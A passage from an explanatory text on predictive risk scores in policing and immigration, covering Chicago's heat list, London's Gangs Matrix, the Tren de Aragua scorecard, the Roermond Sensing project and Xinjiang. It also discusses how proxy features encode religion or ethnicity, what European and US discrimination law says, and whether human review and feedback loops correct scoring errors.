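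The department would not choose people for the list at random, which would have been the cleanest test, but it had left off some people with similar scores. Saunders and colleagues started with 17,754 arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them so that, as a group, they closely resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and other respects. After a year, the listed people were no less likely to have been shot or killed than the comparison group. Listed people were also about 50% more likely to have had a recorded street contact with police, and 2.88 times as likely to have been arrested for a shooting.

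The department explained the arrests by saying that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. Commanders had received almost no guidance on what else to do with the names, and officers had apparently come to use a list of likely victims as a list of suspects. This may have solved some shootings, but the result is based on only nine arrests, and the police data gave no shooting date for four of them. The researchers found no convincing evidence that the list had caused extra violence, though they could not rule it out.

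Later versions worked differently. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), version 5 considered:

- how often someone had been shot, or been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery
- age at the latest arrest
- arrests for violence, drugs and illegal weapons
- gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

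The co-arrest links were gone, but the only training material for commanders still described them. Anyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, a group of 399,412 people by July 2018. An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted the person. Being shot could also raise a score, although a gunshot victim with no arrest record would not have had one.

Some officers misunderstood the list. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the share of members and associates at 95%, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member. The scores were not updated from August 2016 until a new model replaced them in January 2019. Police still included them in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read.

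Later versions of the list may have been more accurate. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on one later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. For the 2013 list, Saunders and colleagues found that 6.8% were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the periods differ, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 through 5. The department shut the program down in November 2019, after years of work funded by $3.8 million in federal grants.

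### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix after the city's 2011 riots. Victims were on it partly by design, because the database was supposed to identify people at risk of either committing gang crime or suffering it, as BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* explains. A boy whom a gang has stabbed, for example, may well be in danger again. The problem is that an officer, a school or a housing office may see his name in a gang database and assume he is at risk of committing gang crime.

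Police intelligence could put friends of gang members on the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix. Everyone listed had a red, amber or green risk rating, which drew on arrests, convictions and intelligence that included social media, according to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that officers treated friendships and appearances in online music videos as signs of gang ties. Someone who grew up on the same estate as gang members could easily have both.

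The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, investigated in 2018. It accepted that tackling violent gang crime was a valid purpose but found police use of the Matrix unlawful, partly because the database did not properly distinguish victims from offenders. BBC News' *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data* reported that police had illegally shared information on hundreds of victims who were not involved in gang crime. The database was created to gather intelligence on about 3,400 suspects.

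Getting off the Matrix did not always end suspicion. Some police kept informal lists of people who no longer met its criteria, and the regulator ordered the force to delete those lists. It also required clear labels for victims and, as Local Government Lawyer reported, better guidance on what counts as gang membership and the intelligence needed to show it. The force removed 374 names and satisfied the regulator, but insisted that the Matrix had "saved lives".

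In 2022, the police settled a case brought with the help of the civil liberties group Liberty and accepted that the way they ran the Matrix had breached the right to private life. They removed more than 1,000 people rated as low risk and, despite the earlier changes, retired the database in February 2024.

### The Tren de Aragua scorecard

Software is not needed for any of this. In March 2025 the US government invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. Immigration officers decided who was a member with the *Alien Enemy Validation Guide*, which became public through a court case. The guide is a paper scorecard that officers fill in by hand. No algorithm learned its weights, but it adds up points much as Mara's score did:

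| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Phone calls about gang business with known members | 10 |
| Messages to or from known members | 6 |
| Tattoos that denote membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Clothing or insignia that indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Frequently being seen with known members | 2 |
| Group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

A person with eight points counted as a member. If a person had six or seven, an officer had to consult a supervisor and a government lawyer before deciding. The officer also had to consult them if all the points came from symbols and associations, so two items involving tattoos and clothing were not supposed to be enough without that consultation.

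That safeguard has a gap. Suppose a man shares an apartment with his cousin, a known member, and they text each other about groceries. Living together is worth two points and the messages six, for a total of eight. Since the guide puts messages in a separate category, he would count as a member without the extra consultation. A photo of the cousins with another member would bring him to ten. The scorecard would then have counted one family relationship three times.

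Experts on the gang told US courts that, unlike some Central American gangs, it does not use tattoos to mark membership. If they are right, a tattoo has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should add no points to the score.

On March 15, 2025, the US government flew 238 Venezuelans to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act. ProPublica and the Texas Tribune, working with Venezuelan journalists, later obtained the government's data on the deportees, which showed that 32 had US criminal convictions, mostly for nonviolent offenses. The reporters checked the deportees' names against lists of about 1,400 alleged gang members kept by Venezuelan officials and Interpol, and found no matches.

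A gang member can have a clean record and be missing from a list, so these checks do not prove that all the men were innocent. The government said that its assessments relied on more than tattoos and that some men without US records were dangerous. But it did not publish the completed scorecards, and the men had little or no chance to challenge the label before they were in a foreign prison. They were released to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange that July.

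### What clustering can justify

Association is still real evidence. People join gangs through brothers and friends, and one shooting can lead to another among people who know each other. The Chicago evaluation shows how strong the pattern is. These are the homicides in the year after the first list came out:

| | People | Killed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Arrested before and linked to a homicide victim, but not listed | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
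| Arrested before, with no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |

Arrestees with a link were killed at about 12 times the rate of those without one. A police department that ignored this would be throwing away useful information. At the same time, more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year, and the list contained only three of the city's 405 homicide victims. (Another 85 victims had no criminal record.)

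As with the courier list, whether a 0.7% risk justifies action depends on what the police do. Suppose that a home visit with an offer of help prevents one in ten of the expected deaths. The city would then need about 1,400 visits to save one life. That could be an excellent use of public money, and anyone who doesn't want the help can refuse it. Nobody would accept locking up 1,400 people for a year to prevent one killing, especially when the score predicts who will be the victim. Saunders and colleagues draw the same distinction between benign and invasive responses.

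Offering someone help requires much weaker evidence than punishing them. Punishment should depend on what the person has done, which a cousin's phone number cannot establish. But help has to be effective, and the 2013 pilot offered little of it. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal program that sent someone to warn people of the danger and connect them with services.

It is also hard to keep a list meant for help from being used for punishment. Chicago's police used later scores to refer people to social services through visits called "custom notifications", but under the department's rules, someone who had received one could face harsher charges if arrested again. That gives people a reason to avoid the visits. A hospital could offer similar help to every patient with a gunshot wound without giving the police a list, including victims whom Chicago's model left out because they had never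 been arrested.

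## When behavior stands in for ethnicity or religion

A risk score can single out a minority even if nobody enters ethnicity or religion into the system. Family and faith affect where people travel, whom they call and when they switch off their phones, so ordinary records of behavior partly reflect both.

### How a model recovers a trait it never sees

Barocas and Selbst pointed out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that facts relevant to a decision can also be reliable signs of membership in a protected group. In a later talk, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), Barocas called such facts "redundant encodings" of the protected trait. Deleting the trait from a database does little good if several other columns encode it.

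Suppose that 3% of the million phone users in Mara's country belong to a religious minority whose main shrine is in a valley near the border. The police don't record anyone's religion, but phone logs show how often people went to the valley in the past four weeks:

| Trips to the valley | People | Minority members | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | 21,600 | 2.4% |
| One to three | 60,000 | 1,800 | 3% |
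| Four (once a week) | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Five or more | 30,000 | 600 | 2% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3% |

Most of the people who went once a week were going to services. Members of the minority were about 49 times as likely as everyone else to go once a week (20% against 0.41%).

Now suppose the police train a model on known couriers. If the smuggling ring moves its cash every week, 60% of couriers might make the weekly trip, whatever their religion. The trip then does help identify smugglers, but a model that relies on it also flags thousands of worshippers.

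But perhaps the ring has no fixed schedule and recruits through families, so that 50 of its 100 couriers belong to the minority. If couriers travel like other members of their own group, about 10 of the 50 minority couriers make the weekly trip, and almost none of the other 50 do. About 10% of all couriers then make the trip, compared with 1% of the public, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Within the minority, though, couriers are no more likely than anyone else to go every week, so the trip predicts who is a courier only because it predicts who belongs to the minority.

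Prince and Schwarcz explain in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) why a model with no data on religion will still give points for the trip. The software searches for anything that goes along with being a known courier, whatever the reason for the link. If the police delete the valley trips, the software may pick up calls to the shrine's office instead, or phones that go silent during services. Prince and Schwarcz call this "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait helps predict the outcome in a way that the other available data cannot capture more directly. Data on who is related to the ring's organizers might do that here, and the model would then rely less on stand-ins for religion.

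Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for features that help a model predict because they are linked to a protected trait. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to a genetic test for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have the genetic risk in their families, so the insurer is discriminating by genetic risk. Black customers may also pay more, but membership would probably predict claims just as well among people of the same race, so Prince and Schwarcz wouldn't call this proxy discrimination by race.

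By one test, a feature is a proxy for a trait if it no longer predicts the outcome among people who share that trait. The valley trip is therefore a proxy for religion if the ring recruits through families, but not if the ring works to a weekly schedule. The police flag the same 6,000 worshippers in either case.

### Revealing a trait and using it

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, examine the program itself rather than why a feature works. They look for a step in the computation that is strongly associated with the protected trait and influences the result. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call the first condition *proxy capacity* and the second *proxy use*.

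The weekly trip raises the chance that someone belongs to the minority from 3% to 60%, so it has some predictive capacity. Datta and colleagues define a perfect proxy as one that allows prediction in both directions. The trip is far from that, because only 20% of the minority make it and 40% of the people who make it are outsiders. Datta and colleagues treat the perfect proxy as a starting point that is too strict for practice, but their reason for requiring both directions is sensible. With enough features, software can predict almost any trait from all of them together, so a ban on one-way prediction would rule out most models.

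An engineer can check whether the score uses the trip count by changing only that count and seeing whether anyone's score changes. If no score changes, the log still reveals religion, but the score doesn't use that information.

Comparing how often the system flags each group can miss proxy use. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to favor white applicants but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably refuse, so that offers and race look unrelated. A police force could do something similar by flagging the weekly worshippers along with thousands of other people whose cases it never opens. The flag rates would match, but only the worshippers would be questioned. Outsiders would have to read the program to find the step that picks out worshippers, and they usually can't when the score is secret.

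Even a complete reading of the program would not settle whether the use is acceptable, and Datta and colleagues leave that decision to people. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) tries to structure the decision by tracing how the trait leads to the result. It starts from a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and they did slightly better than men once the figures were adjusted for that. Gender affected the result through the choice of department. Anyone who accepts that route as fair can call department choice a *resolving variable*.

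Belonging to the minority can lead to the valley trip in several ways. Some members go to worship. Others may go because their families have long worked in cross-border trade, perhaps after other jobs were closed to them. A police force might argue that trade is fair to consider, since smugglers hide among traders, but it would have a harder time defending points for going to a service. The phone log records the same trip for both, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that observed data alone cannot in general show whether a model relies on an unacceptable causal path. The police would therefore have to find out why people travel.

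Kilbertus and colleagues also show why deleting a proxy may not be enough. Mara's score gives half a point for each cell tower. Suppose weekly visits to the valley take a phone past 12 towers it wouldn't otherwise use. If the police delete the trip from the score, a worshipper still gets 6 points for the towers. Under their method, the trip would stay in the score at minus 6 points, which cancels the points from the towers. Religion could still affect the score through other behavior, such as calls to relatives abroad.

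### A test for small, revealing regions

Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a numerical test for when a feature is revealing enough to worry an agency. The paper is about credit, but the test can be applied to any feature. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending company that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

The tester divides the feature's values into regions, such as the rows of the valley table, and finds the share of group members in each. The largest share is the result. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

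T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's base rate, and B is the likelihood ratio that the tester requires between group members and everyone else. For a 3% minority, the starting odds of membership are 3 to 97. Multiplying by a B of 19 gives odds of 57 to 97, which is a probability of 57 / (57 + 97), or about 37%. The weekly row, at 60%, is well over the threshold.

A simpler rule would use the same cutoff, say 95%, for every group. That would protect small groups least:

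| Group's share of the population | Threshold T when B is 19 | B needed to reach a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 20% | 82.6% | 76 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

Under the fixed rule, a feature would count as a proxy only if it were at least 614 times as common in the minority. The valley trip is 49 times as common, so it would count as harmless.

A correlation would not reveal it either. If people in the second row made two trips each and those in the last row made 20, the correlation between trips and minority membership would be only about 0.03, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The weekly travelers are 1% of the population, so they barely affect a correlation, which averages over everyone. The minority's share also rises and then falls as trips increase, because the most frequent visitors are mostly commuters, and no straight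 line fits that pattern. Sharma found the same thing in artificial data. For one feature, group members made up 91% of the most revealing region, but the correlation was 0.02.

Small regions can make a feature fail by chance. If the tester cut the million phone users into 100,000 regions of 10 people, about 15 regions would contain at least four minority members by luck alone, and the feature would fail. Sharma recommends allowing a margin for chance. The tester also has to choose B, since the paper uses 19 and 3 only as illustrations. Barocas had warned that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation is too much. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a US law article, suggests that lawmakers could, over time, develop caps on a variable's "proxy power".

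The test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations of features. With B at 19, two independent features that are each seven times as common in the minority would both pass, but the combination is 49 times as common. A high result shows only that a feature could stand in for ethnicity or religion, since the score may not use that feature.

For police, the biggest obstacle is probably finding out who belongs to the minority. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and home addresses. Sharma warns that the test doesn't work if the feature being tested overlaps with the information used for the estimate, as a zip code does. Travel and phone location also overlap with home addresses, so testing with estimated race is least reliable for the features these systems use.

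### What European and US law forbid

The legal categories matter because they decide whether a court will listen to a security argument at all:

| | What makes it unlawful | Can a security aim justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (Europe) | Worse treatment on grounds of a protected trait, whether or not anyone intended it | Almost never |
| Indirect discrimination (Europe) | A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | Yes, if the rule is proportionate |
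| Disparate treatment (US) | Intent to discriminate, or explicit use of the trait | Rarely, and under a very strict test for race |
| Disparate impact (US) | A neutral practice with much worse results for a protected group | Sometimes, if the practice is necessary, but the rule covers only certain fields |

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) warns against equating direct and indirect discrimination in EU law with disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law, as people often do. Direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment does.

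Using a proxy can count as direct discrimination in Europe if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. According to Weerts and colleagues, British courts ask whether *everyone* the rule disadvantages has the trait. In one case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, so it was direct discrimination, even though men 65 and over got in free.

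The valley trip fails this test because 4,000 of the 10,000 weekly travelers are outsiders. A rule that gave points for visiting Mecca would probably pass, since only Muslims may enter the city. The EU's highest court requires a somewhat less exact match than British courts do, but it has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

A European court would probably treat flagging people for the valley trip as indirect discrimination and ask the police to justify it. The European Court of Human Rights interprets justifications as strictly as possible when ethnicity is at stake. If the ring moves cash every week, the police could argue that checking the 10,000 weekly travelers would find about 60 couriers. They would still have to explain why they couldn't use a feature that spares worshippers. If the ring recruits through families, their argument amounts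 to claiming that members of the minority are more likely to be couriers, which is the reasoning the law exists to prevent.

In the United States, police who let software pick the trip as a risk factor, without knowing that it stood in for religion, would probably not be guilty of disparate treatment. They would be if they had picked it to target the minority. Prince and Schwarcz compare that kind of deliberate choice to redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods in order to avoid Black customers. Disparate-impact law covers unintended effects, but it developed around jobs, housing and credit. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an uneven effect alone does not make a government action unconstitutional. Someone who challenges a police score on constitutional grounds therefore needs evidence of why officials chose a feature, and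 agencies tend to keep that evidence secret.

Discriminatory intent is also easy to hide. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, imagine a company that finds a group, defined by a car model, a postal code and a range of birth years, in which 90% of people have dark skin. A rule against those drivers would mostly affect people with dark skin, but it would look like the product of an odd statistical pattern.

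Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also point out that people can be treated worse because of a trait that discrimination law doesn't protect. Dutch insurers, for example, charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter. Most of the look-alike groups have the same problem. Being an interpreter isn't a protected trait, so Mara could show that the police flag one interpreter in five and still have no discrimination claim.

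### The Sensing project in Roermond

Roermond is a Dutch city of about 42,000 people near the German border, with an outlet shopping center that attracts 8 million visitors a year. Police there ran the Sensing project from January 2019 to October 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Cameras and other sensors recorded cars in and around the city, and software scored each car for the risk that its occupants were coming to shoplift or pick pockets.

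The police kept the exact formula secret. Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) pieced together the likely features from interviews and published material:

- several people in the car
- a route from Germany toward the shopping center
- a Romanian or German license plate
- a small white German rental car, three to five years old
- a link to earlier crimes, or stolen or false plates

When a car scored high enough, officers could stop it under a traffic law and check the identity of everyone in it. The police described the system as neutral. A spokeswoman said it was not predictive, because a person always checked the data, and that it covered more than pickpockets.

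Nationality was part of how the project defined its target before anyone chose a feature. The police were looking for "mobile bandits", their term for traveling foreign groups, mostly from Eastern Europe, rather than for all shoplifters and pickpockets. Their definition excluded anyone who was Dutch, born in the Netherlands or registered as living there, as well as Belgian and German suspects, whom the police presumed not to belong to such groups. From 2010 to 2014, the police recorded 1,854 suspects for these crimes in Roermond, of whom 1,106 were Dutch and 313 met the definition. A system that found every mobile bandit and nobody else would have missed 83% of the suspects.

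Organized groups may do more damage per person than a local teenager who steals a shirt, so the police could have had a reason to focus on them. But the police could have defined the target by organization or repeated theft, regardless of nationality. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) summarizes the routes to unintended discrimination that Barocas and Selbst identified, including how developers define the outcome they want to predict. The Roermond definition explicitly excluded people by nationality, so it is hard to call the result unintended.

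An internal police study associated mobile banditry with Roma, Europe's largest ethnic minority, although Dutch police do not record suspects' ethnicity. The study relied on an estimate by Bulgarian and Romanian police, based on their experience, that Roma groups commit 90% of pickpocketing. Amnesty International concluded that the project discriminated directly by nationality and indirectly by ethnicity.

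The definitions can give different results for the Romanian plate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.2% of visitors to Roermond are Roma, but 10% of people in cars with Romanian plates are. The plate would then be about 55 times as common among Roma visitors as among others, far more than is needed in Sharma's example. But a court would be unlikely to find an inextricable link, because 90% of the people affected would not be Roma.

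The license plate was apparently a poor feature anyway. In 2018 the police said that a Romanian plate added points. The next year they said that Eastern European thieves mostly drove cars with German plates, and by August 2020 they were considering switching off the rule. A German plate is weak evidence of ethnicity, and it is also what ordinary German shoppers have when they drive to the outlet center just across the border. After stopping a car, officers checked whether the people in it had Eastern European nationalities. A test of the score's features alone would miss discrimination at that stage.

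The stops could also make the original belief look better supported. According to Vice, when police investigated a flagged car, they recorded the investigation in their databases as related to "mobile banditry" even when the flag was false.

In a case about similar stops, a Dutch appeals court ruled in June 2020 that police may not use the traffic law to single out cars with Eastern European plates without an objective reason. The EU's highest court had already held in 2008 that fighting crime does not justify systematically processing only the personal data of citizens of other EU countries. The police therefore had good reason to doubt that a security aim would justify a profile defined by nationality.

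### The Xinjiang platform

The rules of Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform were mostly neutral on paper, covering behavior such as foreign travel, contact with people abroad and WhatsApp use, and Chinese officials describe the wider campaign as counterterrorism. The rules might therefore have singled out Muslims by accident, because Muslims in Xinjiang are more likely than their Han Chinese neighbors to have relatives in Kazakhstan or Turkey.

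Other evidence from Human Rights Watch makes an accident very unlikely. It reported that the authorities singled out people with ties to 26 "sensitive" countries, most of which have Muslim majorities. The police app also categorized people as suspicious if they had eagerly raised money for mosques. Such fundraising is itself religious activity, so it isn't useful to call it a proxy for religion.

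Prince and Schwarcz's proposed check is hard to apply here because it needs an outcome, such as later violence. Nobody has published evidence that the platform's features predict such an outcome. Officials may simply have defined religious practice and foreign ties as the threat.

Selective enforcement can also turn a neutral rule into an ethnic one. Suppose 5% of Uyghurs and 5% of Han Chinese have a forbidden app. Having the app is then unrelated to ethnicity, so the rule would pass Sharma's test. But if police inspect 80% of Uyghurs' phones and 1% of Han phones, they will catch 4% of Uyghurs and 0.05% of Han, making Uyghurs 80 times as likely to be caught. An auditor would have to examine whose phones the police inspect as well as the rules.

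Much of the research concerns proxies that software finds by itself. In Roermond and Xinjiang, officials seem to have written the important rules, and the software mainly applied them to far more people than officers could have watched. A Dutch score for checking student grants better illustrates a proxy that nobody appears to have intended.

### What removing a proxy costs

A police force may object that it will catch fewer criminals if it gives up a useful feature, and that can be true. If the ring in Mara's country recruits through families, checking the 10,000 weekly travelers would find about 10 couriers, while checking 10,000 people at random would find one. Police would therefore find about nine fewer couriers if they stopped using the trip as a feature.

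But all nine come from the link with religion. The police would find even more couriers, about 17, by stopping 10,000 members of the minority at random. If accuracy were enough to justify using the weekly trip, it would justify open religious profiling even more. The EU's highest court has rejected that reasoning even in a less sensitive matter, ruling that insurers may not use gender to set premiums, although gender helps predict claims.

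The objection is stronger if the ring moves cash every week. The police would then find 60 couriers by flagging the trip, for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. Instead of dropping the trip from the score, they could look for a detail that separates couriers from worshippers, such as whether the visit coincides with a service.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest models that use only the predictive power a feature has apart from the trait. One way is to include religion during training, so that the model can separate its effect from those of other features, and then score everyone as if they had the same religion. The valley trip would then no longer raise a person's score if the ring recruits through families, but it still would if the ring works to a weekly schedule. However, the police would need a list of people's religions to train the model, and a minority might reasonably fear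 that list more than the score.

Sharma instead proposes adjusting a feature's values until no region of them reveals too much about group membership. In California census data, education helped predict who earned more than $50,000, but having no high-school diploma also pointed to one racial category. Removing education lowered the chance that the model would rank a random high earner above a random low earner from 89.6% to 88.7%. Adjusted versions of education kept between about half and nine-tenths of that 0.9-point benefit. A courier model with fewer good features could lose much more.

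These comparisons also assume that the police know who the couriers are. Half of the known couriers might belong to the minority only because the police search its buses more often. If the ring recruits evenly from the whole population and has no weekly schedule, the 10,000 weekly travelers include about one courier, the same as any other 10,000 people. Removing the weekly trip from the model would then make it look worse when checked against the police's list, without letting any more couriers through.

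## Whether human review and later results correct the errors

Agencies often defend an imprecise score by pointing out that a person checks each flag and that errors can be used to improve the system. The value of the check depends mostly on whether the reviewer has information the software lacked.

### What a reviewer needs to know

As with screening in stages, a second look at the same kind of evidence cannot separate couriers from look-alikes. Suppose a reviewer reads the phone logs of the 50 couriers and 4,000 look-alikes flagged in the larger country, and the couriers' logs are identical to the look-alikes'. If the reviewer is strict and drops 90% of the look-alikes, 90% of the couriers are dropped too, leaving five couriers and 400 look-alikes. Fewer innocent people are searched, but there are still 80 look-alikes for every courier, the same ratio as if the reviewer had dropped 90%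 of the flagged people at random.

Calling employers would work better. If the reviewer can confirm a border job for 90% of the look-alikes and for the 10% of couriers who hold one as cover, 45 couriers and 400 look-alikes remain, or about nine look-alikes for every courier. The individual review the EU court requires therefore protects travelers only to the extent that reviewers have other sources to consult. Reviewers also have to act on what they learn, which the NSA's analysts did not do when they already knew Ahmad Zaidan's job.

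Human review did seem to help in a Colorado trial described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of child protection workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In the trial, which covered 4,681 children, the teams could see a score for a randomly chosen group of families. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in that group than in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both.

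The score relied mostly on a family's past contact with the agency, and the software never received the current allegation. A family with a long history could therefore get a high score even if the new report described nothing that state law counts as abuse. The workers heard the allegation read aloud before they looked at the score, so they could recognize such cases and leave those families alone.

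The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it shows that the score helped the workers. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the software would have done alone, because letting it decide without workers was legally and practically impossible. Their estimates suggest that workers and software together did better than the software would have done alone.

Police reviewers would have a harder job because only 1% of the people on the courier list are couriers, and nobody has reported a concern about the interpreters on it. By comparison, a child with the top score had a 48% predicted chance of entering foster care, and someone had already reported a concern about every child in the trial.

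### How people treat a score

*Automation bias* is following a computer's bad advice, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting its good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

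The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which made almost no difference to the public. Even in the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to answer the question, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but skill may explain part of the gap. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance, so the public had good reason to take advice. Participants could also check the advice against a picture, while a reviewer with only a phone log has no comparable evidence.

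Telling people that a system is biased may not stop them from following it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some used an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some used one that favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, but participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those working alone slightly favored women, while those with the discriminatory AI favored men.

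Participants often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They also overrode the fair AI in favor of the kinds of applicants they already preferred.

Police officers can be selective in the same way. *Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch officers, who trusted and followed its advice when it matched their intuition. In Lee's *Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?* (2025), officers predicted whether young offenders would be rearrested within three years, before and after seeing a score. When officers could see race, they initially gave Black offenders higher predictions than comparable White offenders. Black officers lowered their predictions significantly after seeing the score, but White officers did not. An officer who already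 finds a Romanian license plate suspicious may be the least likely to question a flag based on one.

Studies of other professionals have had mixed results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a lab study in which advice changed 7% of predictions and another study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The 70% doesn't show how much influence the tool had, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it. Some judges outperformed an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes one study in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. In another, child welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when the software displayed the wrong one, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

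Warning reviewers about a score's possible bias might help a little. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when they had an AI's advice and a chart warning of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the AI's recommendations, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the same advice without it.

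None of these experiments tested people who review travel or contact scores. The UK's College of Policing lists a new study of investigators and intelligence analysts. According to the study's description, experiments in their field are lacking.

### When staffing or demand sets the threshold

The threshold often depends on how many people an agency's staff can check or how many leads their superiors want, rather than on how strong the evidence should be before the agency acts against someone. The Colorado agency can't visit every family, and it investigates about 30% of reports. Chicago's police wanted 20 names for each district, even the quiet ones, and Lavender's users reportedly accepted lower ratings when they ran out of targets.

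A list of fixed length fills up no matter how few targets there are. If the police in Mara's country arrest half of the couriers and still ask for the 5,000 highest scores, precision will fall by about half.

According to Policing Insight, some agencies argue that acting on imperfect signals is better than missing a serious risk. A lower threshold does catch more targets. Here is what it might do in the larger country, with invented flag rates for the two lower thresholds:

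| Threshold | Couriers flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 4,000 | 998 | 0.99% |
| Lower | 70 | 7,000 | 5,988 | 0.54% |
| Lowest | 85 | 11,000 | 29,940 | 0.21% |

Moving from the original threshold to the lower one catches 20 more couriers but adds about 8,000 flags, so only 1 in 400 of the new flags is correct. Moving to the lowest threshold catches another 15 couriers and adds about 28,000 flags, or 1 correct flag in 1,900. A commander who looks only at the precision of the whole list will overestimate how likely the added names are to be couriers.

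The review also gets worse as the threshold falls. If staff have ten minutes for each of the original 5,048 flags, they have just under four minutes per flag at the lower threshold and about 74 seconds at the lowest, which isn't long enough to reach an employer. Intelligence officers described reviews of Lavender's output that took about 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong.

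### How searches shape the next round of data

The police can learn from a mistake only if they discover it and record it. At the original threshold, the software fails to flag 50 couriers, and its next version may treat them as innocent unless the police catch them some other way. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes a similar problem for lenders, who never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

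The data can also fail to show that a flag was wrong. Suppose an officer stops Mara, finds nothing, and records the stop but not the result. If the next version of the score adds 5 points for each earlier stop, her score rises from 74 to 79. A second fruitless stop raises it to 84, so even a threshold of 80 would no longer spare her.

The Colorado score could work this way, because even an investigation that found nothing might count as past contact with the agency.

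Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled a loop like this with an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in district A, and black balls for recorded crimes in district B. Each day:

1. The police draw a ball at random and send their only officer to the matching district.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
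3. The police put the ball back, and if the officer found a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

If the districts have equal crime rates, the police never learn this, because the long-run share of red balls depends on the starting records and on luck. The same could happen in the earlier bus and car example, where the police know of 18 couriers from buses and two from cars, although the true numbers are equal. If they do 90% of their searches on buses, they will find about nine couriers there for every one in a car, which seems to confirm the original list.

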